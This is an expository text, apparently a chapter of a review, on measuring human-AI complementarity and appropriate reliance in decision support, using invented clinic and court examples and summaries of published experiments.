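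Complementarity is therefore impossible if the weight never varies, because the covariance is then zero. The weight did not vary for the clinic's doctor, who kept a quarter of their own answers whether these were right or wrong. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of patient.

These results assume that the combined loss for each kind of patient lies between the doctor's loss and the algorithm's. The disease example doesn't meet this assumption, because the combined loss there was below both. Under the same assumption, Donahue and colleagues prove that a complementary system can't do better than the unaided person for every group. In the table, the second kind of patient would be better off with the doctor alone.

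A natural suggestion is to let confidence settle each disagreement, by following whichever party is more certain. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that this can fail even if both parties are perfectly calibrated. Here is an invented example with 200 patients:

| AI's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
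|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 80 | 30 |

Each party gives 100 patients an 80% probability of having the disease, and 80 of them have it. Each gives the other 100 a probability of 30%, and 30 of them have it. Both parties are therefore calibrated, and each alone diagnoses 150 of the 200 patients correctly. When they disagree, the party who says 80% is more confident than the one who says 30%, so following the more confident party means diagnosing the disease in all 40 disagreements. None of those 40 patients has it, and the number of correct diagnoses falls to 130. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

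The theorem generalises this. Any fixed rule that turns the two parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A party can safely overrule the other only when it is completely certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because a calibrated party is right in 95% of all the cases where it has that confidence, but may be right less often in those where the other party disagrees.

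The theorem means that calibrated confidence alone cannot guarantee complementarity, not that complementarity is rare. Someone with a record of both parties' predictions in the example would notice that the disease is always absent when the two disagree, and could use this to diagnose 170 patients correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either independent predictions or data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A clinic can't assume independence, so it should record both opinions and the outcome for each case.

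### What the experiments have found

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and her co-authors is the best-known evidence on how often complementarity occurs. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons (effect sizes) among them.

The review expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means the human-AI system did better than whatever the researchers compared it with.

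| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better of the two, person stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better of the two, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

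On average, AI helped people, but the combination was not complementary. There was a statistically significant difference between decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, such as writing, where they produced open-ended work. However, only 34 comparisons involved creation tasks, too few to establish a gain for that type of task.

The comparison by relative strength is more informative for decision support. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI. They illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment where the AI was 73% accurate on every task. People classifying bird images were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69%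 accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI in either task, participants had to correct its wrong answers at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they spoiled its right ones. Only the people classifying birds did so.

We can infer little about any particular clinic from an average over such different experiments, since nearly all the variation in the complementarity results (97.7%) came from something other than sampling error. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The review covers only what researchers chose to test, and they mostly measured overall accuracy, so it could miss systems in which people prevent rare but disastrous errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate current language models and mostly used systems that classify things.

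Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, address that last concern with a review restricted to generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons, and barely overlaps with the earlier review. On average, the person and AI together outperformed the person alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also had a score for the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

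The old result therefore wasn't limited to older AI, although the newer estimate rests on only 54 experiments. The intervals of the two reviews overlap, so they provide no clear evidence that the loss has grown. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the new review, and agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so experiments with the newest models probably enter it late.

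More recent experiments still often test only for augmentation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were 70.8% accurate alone and 82.6% accurate with a language model. Establishing complementarity would also require comparing the 82.6% with the model's own accuracy on the same questions. The results for supporting citations illustrate how hard it is to help people tell good advice from bad. Physicians who had been wrong were more likely to adopt a right answer from the model when it came with a supporting citation (77% compared with 34%). But physicians who had been right were also less likely to resist a wrong answer that had one (35% compared with 92%).

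### A relative measure with no price

Complementarity compares a system only with its own parts, so a bad system can meet this standard while a better one fails it. A doctor who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time are complementary if they reach 50% together. Now suppose a clinic's AI improves from 80% to 95%, and the doctor's accuracy with its help rises from 84% to 93%. The system is no longer complementary, even though it makes 90 more right decisions in every 1,000. The comparison is still useful because it gives the clinic a reason to consider using the new AI alone. But it doesn't show which of the two systems serves patients better, or how close a system comes to the rational benchmark.

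Ferrario and colleagues raise this objection and also point out that complementarity is known only afterwards. Measuring it requires the correct answers as well as the separate decisions of the person and the AI, and a doctor deciding how to treat a patient doesn't yet have the correct answer. Accuracy is also known only afterwards, but a good record can still be a reason to trust the next decision. They use complementarity as one piece of evidence that a process is reliable, within a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. A change to the model can quickly make this evidence outdated, as the updates to Marvin did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

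A further objection is that complementarity is a yes-or-no property, blind to the size of the gain and what it costs. Ferrario and his co-authors therefore define the gross gain as

Δ = min(L_H, L_AI) − L_HAI

and the *net complementarity gain* as Δ − λ*c*, where *c* is the cost of working together and λ converts that cost into units of loss. If *c* is in hours, λ is the number of errors that an hour of work must prevent to be worthwhile.

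Suppose the clinic redesigns its system and gets 830 decisions right. The loss is 170, compared with 200 for the AI alone, so Δ is 30 errors. The doctor spends six minutes on each of the 1,000 cases, or 100 hours in total. All of that time counts because the AI alone would need none of it. If the clinic sets λ at 0.2 errors per hour, the net gain is 30 − 20, or 10 errors. If it sets λ at 0.5, the net gain is 30 − 50, or −20, and the collaboration isn't worth the doctor's time.

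A protocol that takes less of the doctor's time might be better even if it prevents fewer errors. Suppose the doctor reviews only the 300 cases on which the AI is least certain, which takes 30 hours and prevents 24 errors. The net gain is 18 errors when λ is 0.2 and 9 when λ is 0.5. At either value, this is better than reviewing every case.

Choosing λ is the hard part. Ferrario and his co-authors suggest using an existing policy, adapting the thresholds health economists use to decide whether a treatment is worth its price, or consulting experts and the people affected. They expect institutions such as hospitals to set λ high because working together is expensive there. But the more harm an error does, the more time it is worth taking to prevent it, which is a reason to set λ lower.

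Net gain is defined only when Δ is positive, so the original clinic, with 770 right decisions, has no net complementarity gain to calculate. If the law requires a doctor, though, the clinic can do a similar calculation for augmentation, comparing the 90 errors the AI prevents with the cost of the software and any extra time the doctor spends using it.

Ferrario and his co-authors advise regulators not to require complementarity, because developers would then aim to pass a relative test and might neglect the rest of the system. A developer could even make the test easier by supplying a weaker AI, since the combination would then have a lower score to beat. Regulators who want better decisions would do better to ask for the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the costs.

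### Building the AI for what the person lacks

Designers should therefore build the AI to make up for what the person lacks. Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how well they do this. The clinic's AI makes 200 errors, and in 60 of those cases the doctor is wrong too. Suppose another model also makes 200 errors, but the doctor is wrong in only 20 of those cases. If someone always chose correctly between the doctor and the AI when they disagreed, the clinic would get 940 decisions right with the first model and 980 with the second.

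But replacing the model would not help if the doctor still kept a quarter of their own answers regardless of who was right. The doctor would correct 45 of the AI's errors and replace 75 of its right answers with wrong ones, for the same total of 770. If the doctor instead learned to keep 60% of their own answers when only they were right, and still kept 25% when only the AI was right, the clinic would get 819 decisions right with the first model and 833 with the second. The design has to give the doctor both different help and a way to recognise when to use it.

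Several methods focus on what the AI contributes. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes how to fine-tune language models to point out which relevant information in a text the decision-maker has not yet used. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites research on training models to complement people and on *learning to defer*, in which a model learns which cases to leave to the person. With learning to defer, the person also doesn't have to judge in each case whether to trust the AI.

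Designers can also divide the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 review tried this. Their average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to establish a gain. The 2026 review found better results where people and AI divided the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. This is encouraging, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

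Where the AI is much more accurate, the person's best role may be narrow. An algorithm that predicts whether someone will go out tonight may have no record that he has just broken his leg, and a person who has seen the plaster cast can safely overrule it. The exception that Peng and his co-authors make for complete certainty supports giving people this kind of veto. The more accurate the AI becomes, the more sparingly people need to use the veto. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a person who corrects all its errors but spoils 1% of its right answers will only about match its accuracy.

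## Appropriate reliance and the best use of the available information

A doctor who works with a more accurate AI can improve on it only by overruling it in the right cases. Researchers call this skill *appropriate reliance*, usually defined as following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, and rejecting right advice is *under-reliance*.

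The definition is attractive because it requires people to judge the advice as well as trust it. Someone who accepts everything an accurate AI recommends may do well overall, but still fails whenever the AI is wrong. The definition also covers both automation bias and algorithm aversion. To apply it, researchers need only a record of the advice, the decisions and the right answers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, 20 of them with novices. The experiments measured it in three ways, all of which sort decisions by whether the person and the AI were right. Ten studies used the simplest, which counts how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task, this is the same as counting how often their final decisions are right, since rejecting wrong advice leaves only the right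 answer. The clinic's doctor made 770 right decisions in 1,000, so they would score 77%. But in 540 of those cases the doctor and the AI had the same right answer from the start, so the score doesn't show that the doctor relied on the AI at all.

Another ten studies used a measure that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leaves out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that in those cases nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The measure has two parts. The clinic's doctor switched to the AI's answer in 195 of the 260 cases where only the AI was right, so the doctor's *relative AI reliance* was 75%. The doctor kept the first answer in 35 of the 140 cases where only the doctor was right, so the doctor's *relative self-reliance* was 25%.

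### What hindsight gets wrong

These measures depend on information that the doctor doesn't have when deciding. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry. Taking the umbrella was still the right choice if it had the higher expected score given the forecast.

Suppose the clinic's doctor can see whether a patient looks typical for their condition, but can see nothing else that helps to predict whether the doctor or the AI is right. The 400 disagreements look like this:

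| | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient looks typical | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Patient looks atypical | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The best strategy is to follow the AI for typical patients and keep the doctor's answer for atypical ones. This settles 300 of the 400 disagreements correctly. The doctor and the AI are both right in another 540 cases, so the clinic gets 840 decisions right. With perfect hindsight, the total would be 940.

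By the usual measures, this ideal strategy shows both over-reliance and under-reliance, because it follows the AI in 20 cases where the AI is wrong and overrules it in 80 cases where the AI is right. Its relative AI reliance is 69%, lower than the real doctor's 75%. A researcher who looked only at that figure would advise the ideal doctor to trust the AI more, which would make the decisions worse.

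Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet when researchers count the errors, they often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much. In the clinic, for example, the doctor wrongly followed the AI 105 times and wrongly overruled it only 65 times, but would have done better by always following it.

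*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard *outcome-graded* reliance and contrasts it with *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the person or the AI had the better expected performance. The two standards agree if people can check the advice before acting on it. For example, if an AI highlights a path through a maze, a person can trace the path to see whether the AI is right, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

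Fok and Weld list 29 tasks in which earlier studies tested explanations. In five of these tasks, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three they did so even without explanations. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so this is not an independent test. Still, the role of verification may explain why grading reliance by outcome seems fair for mazes but unfair for predictions of re-arrest, which people can't check when they make the decision.

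A hindsight score can also rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often tends to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. The paper cautions that these gains are not evidence that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect.

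### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues replace hindsight with a comparison between the person and an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own answer and the AI's. The *reliance level* is how often the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer).

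The clinic's doctor follows the AI in 300 of 400 disagreements, so γ is 75%.

The *rational baseline* is the score of someone who must follow the same source every time and picks the better one. If S is the score of an answer and E is the average over all cases, the baseline is

R∅ = max(E[S(person's answer)], E[S(AI's answer)]).

A complementary system has to beat this score. The *rational benchmark* is the score of someone who looks at each case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in cases like this one, and picks the source with the higher expected score:

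R = E[max(E[S(person's answer) | signal], E[S(AI's answer) | signal])].

The signal consists of the facts of the case and the two answers. This ideal decision-maker's reliance level is the *appropriate reliance level*. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower. The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most anyone can gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

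Guo and colleagues then calculate Rᵐ, the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level. For the clinic, the ideal decision-maker would have to follow the AI in exactly 75% of disagreements, but could choose which ones. If B is the person's real score, the shortfall from the benchmark has two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ.

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

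Suppose the clinic's doctor follows the AI for 150 of the 200 typical patients and 150 of the 200 atypical ones, and cannot tell within either group when the AI is right. The doctor then settles 230 disagreements correctly, 140 for typical patients and 90 for atypical ones, which again gives a total of 770. An ideal decision-maker with the same reliance level would follow the AI for all 200 typical patients and 100 of the atypical ones, and settle 280 disagreements correctly.

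| | Right decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Rational benchmark, R | 840 |
| Best score at the doctor's reliance level, Rᵐ | 820 |
| Rational baseline, R∅ (always follow the AI) | 800 |
| Doctor's real score, B | 770 |

Δ is 40 decisions, so the reliance loss is 20/40, or 0.5, and the discrimination loss is 50/40, or 1.25. They add up to 1.75, and any total above 1 means the person and the AI together do worse than the baseline.

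The appropriate reliance level is 50%, so the doctor, who follows the AI 75% of the time, over-relies on it. But the doctor follows it just as often for atypical patients as for typical ones, which causes a larger loss than the over-reliance. If the clinic persuaded the doctor to follow the AI half the time, the number of right decisions in 100 cases of each kind would fall to 740. The reliance loss would be zero and the discrimination loss would be 2.5. A doctor who can't tell the two kinds of patient apart should follow the AI every time, even though that is further from the appropriate level.

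Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points because some departures from the ideal reliance level barely lower the score. If the doctor and the AI were equally good with atypical patients, it wouldn't matter whether the doctor relied on the AI for those patients.

The two losses need different remedies. People who follow an AI too rarely may not know how accurate it is, so a designer can show them its results on past cases. People who follow it in the wrong cases need help recognising those cases, or a reason to examine each case more carefully. The clinic could flag patients who look atypical and tell the doctor how the AI has performed on similar patients. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other, so a designer should measure both again after applying one.

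### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyze three earlier experiments. In the first, published in 2019, Lai and Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People made better decisions and accepted more of the AI's predictions when the display gave them more information from the AI. The reanalysis showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that the rational benchmark was barely above the rational baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting people's answers, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity.

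The reanalysis also compared two of Lai and Tan's displays, one that coloured the words that had influenced the AI and one that stated the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar with both, but discrimination loss was lower when people knew the AI's accuracy. This is surprising, because one accuracy figure for all the reviews can't show which predictions are wrong. People may have used it to decide how sure they had to be before overruling the AI.

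The second experiment, by Bansal and co-authors in 2021, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI chosen to be about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either alone, with or without explanations, and no kind of explanation improved their results further. The researchers suspected over-reliance because explanations helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong. According to the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

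If people's general level of trust in the AI was nearly right, warning them to trust it less would do little good. Guo and colleagues instead suggest explanations that show how often the AI's answer has been right in similar cases, because most explanations show only how the AI reached its answer. The reanalysis also showed that, although the system was complementary, people had gained only a small part of what was possible.

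In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first. The study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the groups' baselines and benchmarks differed, and that people who predicted first did better relative to them. In the main analysis, these people also had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. But in an appendix that reports a second estimate of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues describe the difference in reliance loss the other way round, so this part of the finding is uncertain.

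Both losses are fractions of Δ, which also makes them harder to compare between experiments. The same number of errors produces a much larger loss when there is little to gain. In Lai and Tan's experiment, where Δ was small, a large loss could come from only a few wrong decisions. Researchers should therefore report the scores as well as the fractions.

### When choosing between two answers is not enough

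Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that complementarity is impossible if the final answer in every case is either the person's or the AI's, however well the person chooses. This seems to make appropriate reliance pointless, yet the clinic's ideal doctor, who only chooses between two answers, gets 840 decisions right, while the AI alone gets 800.

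The theorem uses a stricter definition of complementarity than most research does. The usual definition compares the system's average loss with the lower of two averages, the person's and the AI's. Ferrario takes the lower loss in each case first and averages afterwards:

Ψ = average of min(ℓ_H, ℓ_AI) − average of ℓ_HAI.

Here ℓ_H, ℓ_AI and ℓ_HAI are the losses of the person, the AI and the system on a single case, and complementarity requires Ψ > 0. The proof is that an answer chosen from two can't have a lower loss than the better of them, and since this is true in every case, it is true on average.

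The system therefore has to beat Ferrario's benchmark, which is someone who chooses with perfect hindsight. In the clinic, that person would be wrong only in the 60 cases where the doctor and the AI are both wrong. A doctor who got 940 decisions right would equal the benchmark but not beat it. The ideal doctor makes 40 fewer errors than the AI alone, but 100 more than the benchmark.

Ferrario recommends the stricter definition where errors in individual cases matter, as in medical diagnosis or court decisions, and considers the usual one sufficient where average performance is the main concern. But even when the stakes are high, a doctor can't use information that nobody had at the time. If the clinic rejected the ideal doctor for not meeting the stricter definition and used the AI alone, it would make 40 more errors. The usual definition is the better guide for deciding whether to combine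 a person with an AI, and choosing well can be enough to meet it.

The theorem is more useful as a reminder that people can combine their own estimate with the AI's instead of choosing between them. Suppose a person values a house at $160,000, an AI values it at $135,000, and it sells for $150,000. The average of the two estimates, $147,500, is closer to the sale price than either one. Ferrario shows that such averages can beat even the hindsight benchmark when the answers are numbers and the loss is the squared error.

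He proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this is impossible under common loss functions if the combined probability always lies between the two original ones. But the best combination can lie outside that range. In the earlier disease example, the doctor's examination and the AI's reading each raised the probability of disease to about 17%, but together they raised it to about 80%.

That example also shows a limit of Guo and colleagues' benchmark. The doctor and the AI would each recommend treating nobody, so they would never disagree and Δ would be zero. Yet someone who combined the two results could avoid 271 errors per 100,000 patients. The benchmark is an upper bound on performance only for people who must adopt one of the two answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle on a number different from both answers.

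### Finding information that people leave unused

A high discrimination loss shows that someone is following the AI in the wrong cases, but not what information would help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to identify that information. Its ideal decision-maker can take any action, not just adopt one of two answers.

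They define the *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV) of a piece of information, V, relative to a record of someone's decisions, D. If R( ) is the best expected score obtainable from whatever is in the brackets, then

ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D).

The ideal decision-maker first does as well as possible using only the record of a person's decisions, and then using V too. If the score rises, V contains something useful that the decisions don't reflect. If it doesn't, either V is irrelevant or the person has already used it. The method assumes that any information a person uses shows up in their decisions. It is closely related to v(A | H), but uses recorded decisions in place of everything the person knows.

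Suppose someone at the clinic sees only the doctor's and the AI's recommendations. If the AI is equally reliable whichever way the two disagree, the best they can do is follow the AI, which gives 800 right decisions. Also knowing whether each patient looks typical raises this to 840. Because of those 40 extra right decisions, the clinic should make sure that the doctor notices whether each patient looks typical.

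To estimate ACIV from real data, a researcher trains one model to predict outcomes from the decisions alone and another to predict them from the decisions and V. The researcher uses each model's predictions to choose the best action in each case. The estimate is the difference between the average scores of the two sets of actions. The researcher has to test the models on cases they were not trained on, because otherwise chance patterns in the training data may distort the estimate.

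Guo and colleagues tested whether ACIV can identify the more helpful of two AIs. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses each, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six facts about each house. The researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people would find them hard to use. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the first AI's ACIV, measured relative to people's own estimates, was more than twice the second's.

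Across all the displays, the first AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points and the second by 5.96. This difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the intervals around the two figures overlap. The information shown alongside the prediction had a larger effect. A standard explanation listed how much each fact had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. A new version also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked.

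| Display with the first AI | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 |
| Standard explanation | 5.88 |
| Standard explanation with highlights | 6.94 |

With the second AI, the highlighted explanation reduced errors by only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average across all displays. Highlights may therefore do more harm than good when an AI has little to add. The experiment also favoured the method, because the researchers had given one AI information that they had made hard for people to use. It shows that ACIV can detect such a difference, but not how often it occurs in practice.

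Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' written reports on real chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked. A hospital could use the same analysis to choose the model that adds most to what its radiologists already report.

ACIV can also identify specific information that people overlook. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applied an early version of the method to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. Participants gave an answer, saw a prediction from an AI that was about 65% accurate, and could then change their answer. Of seven visible features of the videos, a flickering face was the one people could have gained most from using better, and the AI already used it well.

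Seeing the AI's predictions helped people somewhat, but they still used the flicker much less well than the AI did. In the 2025 analysis of the same experiment, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% before they saw the predictions and about 30% afterwards.

A designer could tell viewers to look for flickering faces, as well as showing them the AI's verdict. But the analysis measures what an ideal decision-maker would gain from knowing about the flicker. Actual viewers might miss it or give it too much weight, so the designer would still need to test this instruction. The early study also considered only seven features, and people may miss other clues that nobody had labelled.

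### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

The benchmark for people's decisions is someone who applies Bayes' rule and knows how often an AI is right for each kind of patient. Hullman and colleagues argue that this provides a fixed point from which to measure how far people's decisions fall short. The comparison may seem unfair, since nobody works through Bayes' rule before every decision and few doctors know how often the AI is right for each kind of patient. They reply that using the benchmark doesn't require assuming that people are rational, or even nearly so, and that anyone who prefers another standard should justify it just as rigorously.

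This is a good reply if the aim is to learn how much better decisions could be, but it is less convincing as a way to find fault with the person. If nobody has told the clinic's doctor that the AI does badly with atypical patients, the discrimination loss of 1.25 is still real and the clinic still has a reason to reduce it. But it would be wrong to call the loss evidence of poor judgment, because the clinic failed to give the doctor the necessary information.

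The same problem explains why Hullman and colleagues accepted only 10 of the 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in human decisions. Seven of those 10 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three did so only in some. In those three, people in one condition may have done better simply because they knew more. Another 25 studies did not provide enough information, and four described their methods too vaguely to tell.

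Participants also need to know what counts as success. Only seven of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so practice may have improved since.

Researchers sometimes defend leaving such details out by saying that people bring their own knowledge to a task. Hullman and colleagues object that this grades participants on whether their beliefs happen to match the researcher's data. It is better to ask people for their own prediction first and include it in the decision problem, as the measure of reliance loss does. Another objection is that a single clear score can narrow what people care about. That is a concern in medicine or law, but vague instructions don't solve it, because they leave participants guessing what the researcher wants.

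Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways in which people can lose points even when they have the information they need. They may start with the wrong idea of how common an outcome is, misread the display, revise their beliefs by too much or too little, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. A doctor who misreads a chart needs a clearer chart, while one who reads it correctly but treats too many healthy patients may need a clearer threshold for treatment. These errors are often hard to separate in practice because doing so usually requires extra questions during the experiment.

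The benchmark is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how often the person and the AI are right in similar cases, and no two patients or hotel reviews are identical. If a researcher treats every case as unique, each has only one recorded outcome, and the "ideal" decision-maker appears to know that outcome in advance. For the clinic, this would put the benchmark at 940, the same as the hindsight score. If the researcher puts all the disagreements into one group, the benchmark falls to 800. Dividing the patients into typical and atypical gives 840.

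Guo and colleagues therefore calculate two estimates of the benchmark. For the high one, they treat every recorded case as a separate signal. For the low one, they group similar cases and choose the number of groups by checking how well the result holds up on data they set aside. Their main results for the three experiments use the high estimate, which can exaggerate how much room people had to improve, but they report that the low estimate supports the same conclusions. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even the high estimate was only slightly above the baseline, which strengthens the case that there was little to gain.

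A clinic that uses this method should choose its groups before looking at the outcomes and report both estimates. It also needs enough disagreements in each group. If the doctor and the AI disagree about 200 atypical patients and the AI is right about 80 of them, the clinic can be fairly confident that the doctor is right more often in such cases. If the AI were right about 8 out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and the clinic couldn't tell whether the doctor should follow it.

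## The effect of support on decisions in real use

The clinic in the earlier example knew what its doctor would have decided without the AI for each of the 1,000 patients. Real hospitals and courts rarely know this. A hospital that installs a tool sees only what its doctors decide afterwards. If they make fewer mistakes than in the year before, the reason may be new staff or easier patients. Many statisticians and economists therefore treat evaluation as a causal question and ask whether providing support leads people to make better decisions than they would have made without it.

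The main argument for this standard is that it matches the choice an institution faces. A hospital can choose whether to provide AI advice and in what form, but it can't choose to have doctors who follow the advice in exactly the right cases. The effect of providing the advice includes everything that happens next, even if doctors ignore it, misread it or start paying attention to different things.

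### Offering advice and following it

Let D(1) be the decision a person would make in a given case with the AI's advice available, and D(0) the decision they would make without it. The *effect of offering advice* is the average quality of D(1) minus that of D(0). The *effect of following advice* is the average quality of the AI's recommendation minus that of D(0). In the clinic, offering the advice added 90 right decisions per 1,000, but following it every time would have added 120.

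Comparing the cases where people followed advice with the cases where they didn't can give a misleading estimate of the effect of following it, because people choose when to do so. If a doctor follows the AI for patients with textbook symptoms and ignores it for puzzling ones, her results will be better when she follows it, even if she would have made the same decisions without it.

People may also never look at the advice. In the child protection trial in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), social workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they had access to it. If the tool makes no difference unless someone consults it, its average effect in the decisions where workers consulted it is at most about 1.37 times the effect of offering it (1 ÷ 0.73). The multiple would be lower if workers consulted the tool more often than the records show. An agency deciding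 whether to buy the tool should use the effect of offering it, because its staff may not always consult it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To measure either effect on the quality of decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were right, but the decision itself often keeps them from finding out. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants before trial, and 12 of the 60 reoffend (courts usually measure this by new arrests). If the judge had released all 100, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 40 reoffended, to 52%, if all of them did.

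This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

Of the defendants the judge released, 20% reoffended, but we can't assume the same rate for the 40 the judge detained. The judge presumably detained the people who seemed most likely to reoffend, perhaps because of something in court that no data set records. Selective labels are also a problem for model-centred tests, because a developer who tests a model only on released defendants doesn't know how accurate it is for detained ones.

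### Randomising the advice

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a simple experiment avoids much of this problem. For each case, researchers randomly decide whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The judge makes the final decision either way, so a court can run the experiment even where the law forbids automated decisions.

They count two kinds of error. A *false negative* is releasing someone who then reoffends. A *false positive* is detaining someone who would not have reoffended if released. Here are invented results for two groups of 100 defendants:

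| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and did not reoffend | 48 | 54 |
| Released and reoffended | 12 | 10 |
| Detained | 40 | 36 |

The advice reduced the false negatives, which we can observe, from 12 to 10. We can't observe the false positives, because those defendants were detained. But because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, about the same number in each, *N*, would not have reoffended if released. The judge therefore made *N* − 48 false positives without the advice and *N* − 54 with it. Whatever *N* is, the advice prevented 6 false positives, and so 8 errors in total, though we don't know how many errors the judge made in either group.

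The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. If a false positive does ℓ times as much harm as a false negative, the change in loss from offering advice is

(FN₁ − FN₀) − ℓ(TN₁ − TN₀),

where FN is the proportion of false negatives, TN is the proportion of people whom the judge released and who did not reoffend, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the advice. In the example, this is −2 − 6ℓ per 100 cases, which is an improvement for any positive ℓ. Now suppose the advice had made the judge stricter, so that only 45 people were free without reoffending and 7 were free and reoffended. The change would be −5 + 3ℓ, so the advice would be an improvement only if a false positive were less than about 1.67 times as harmful as a false negative.

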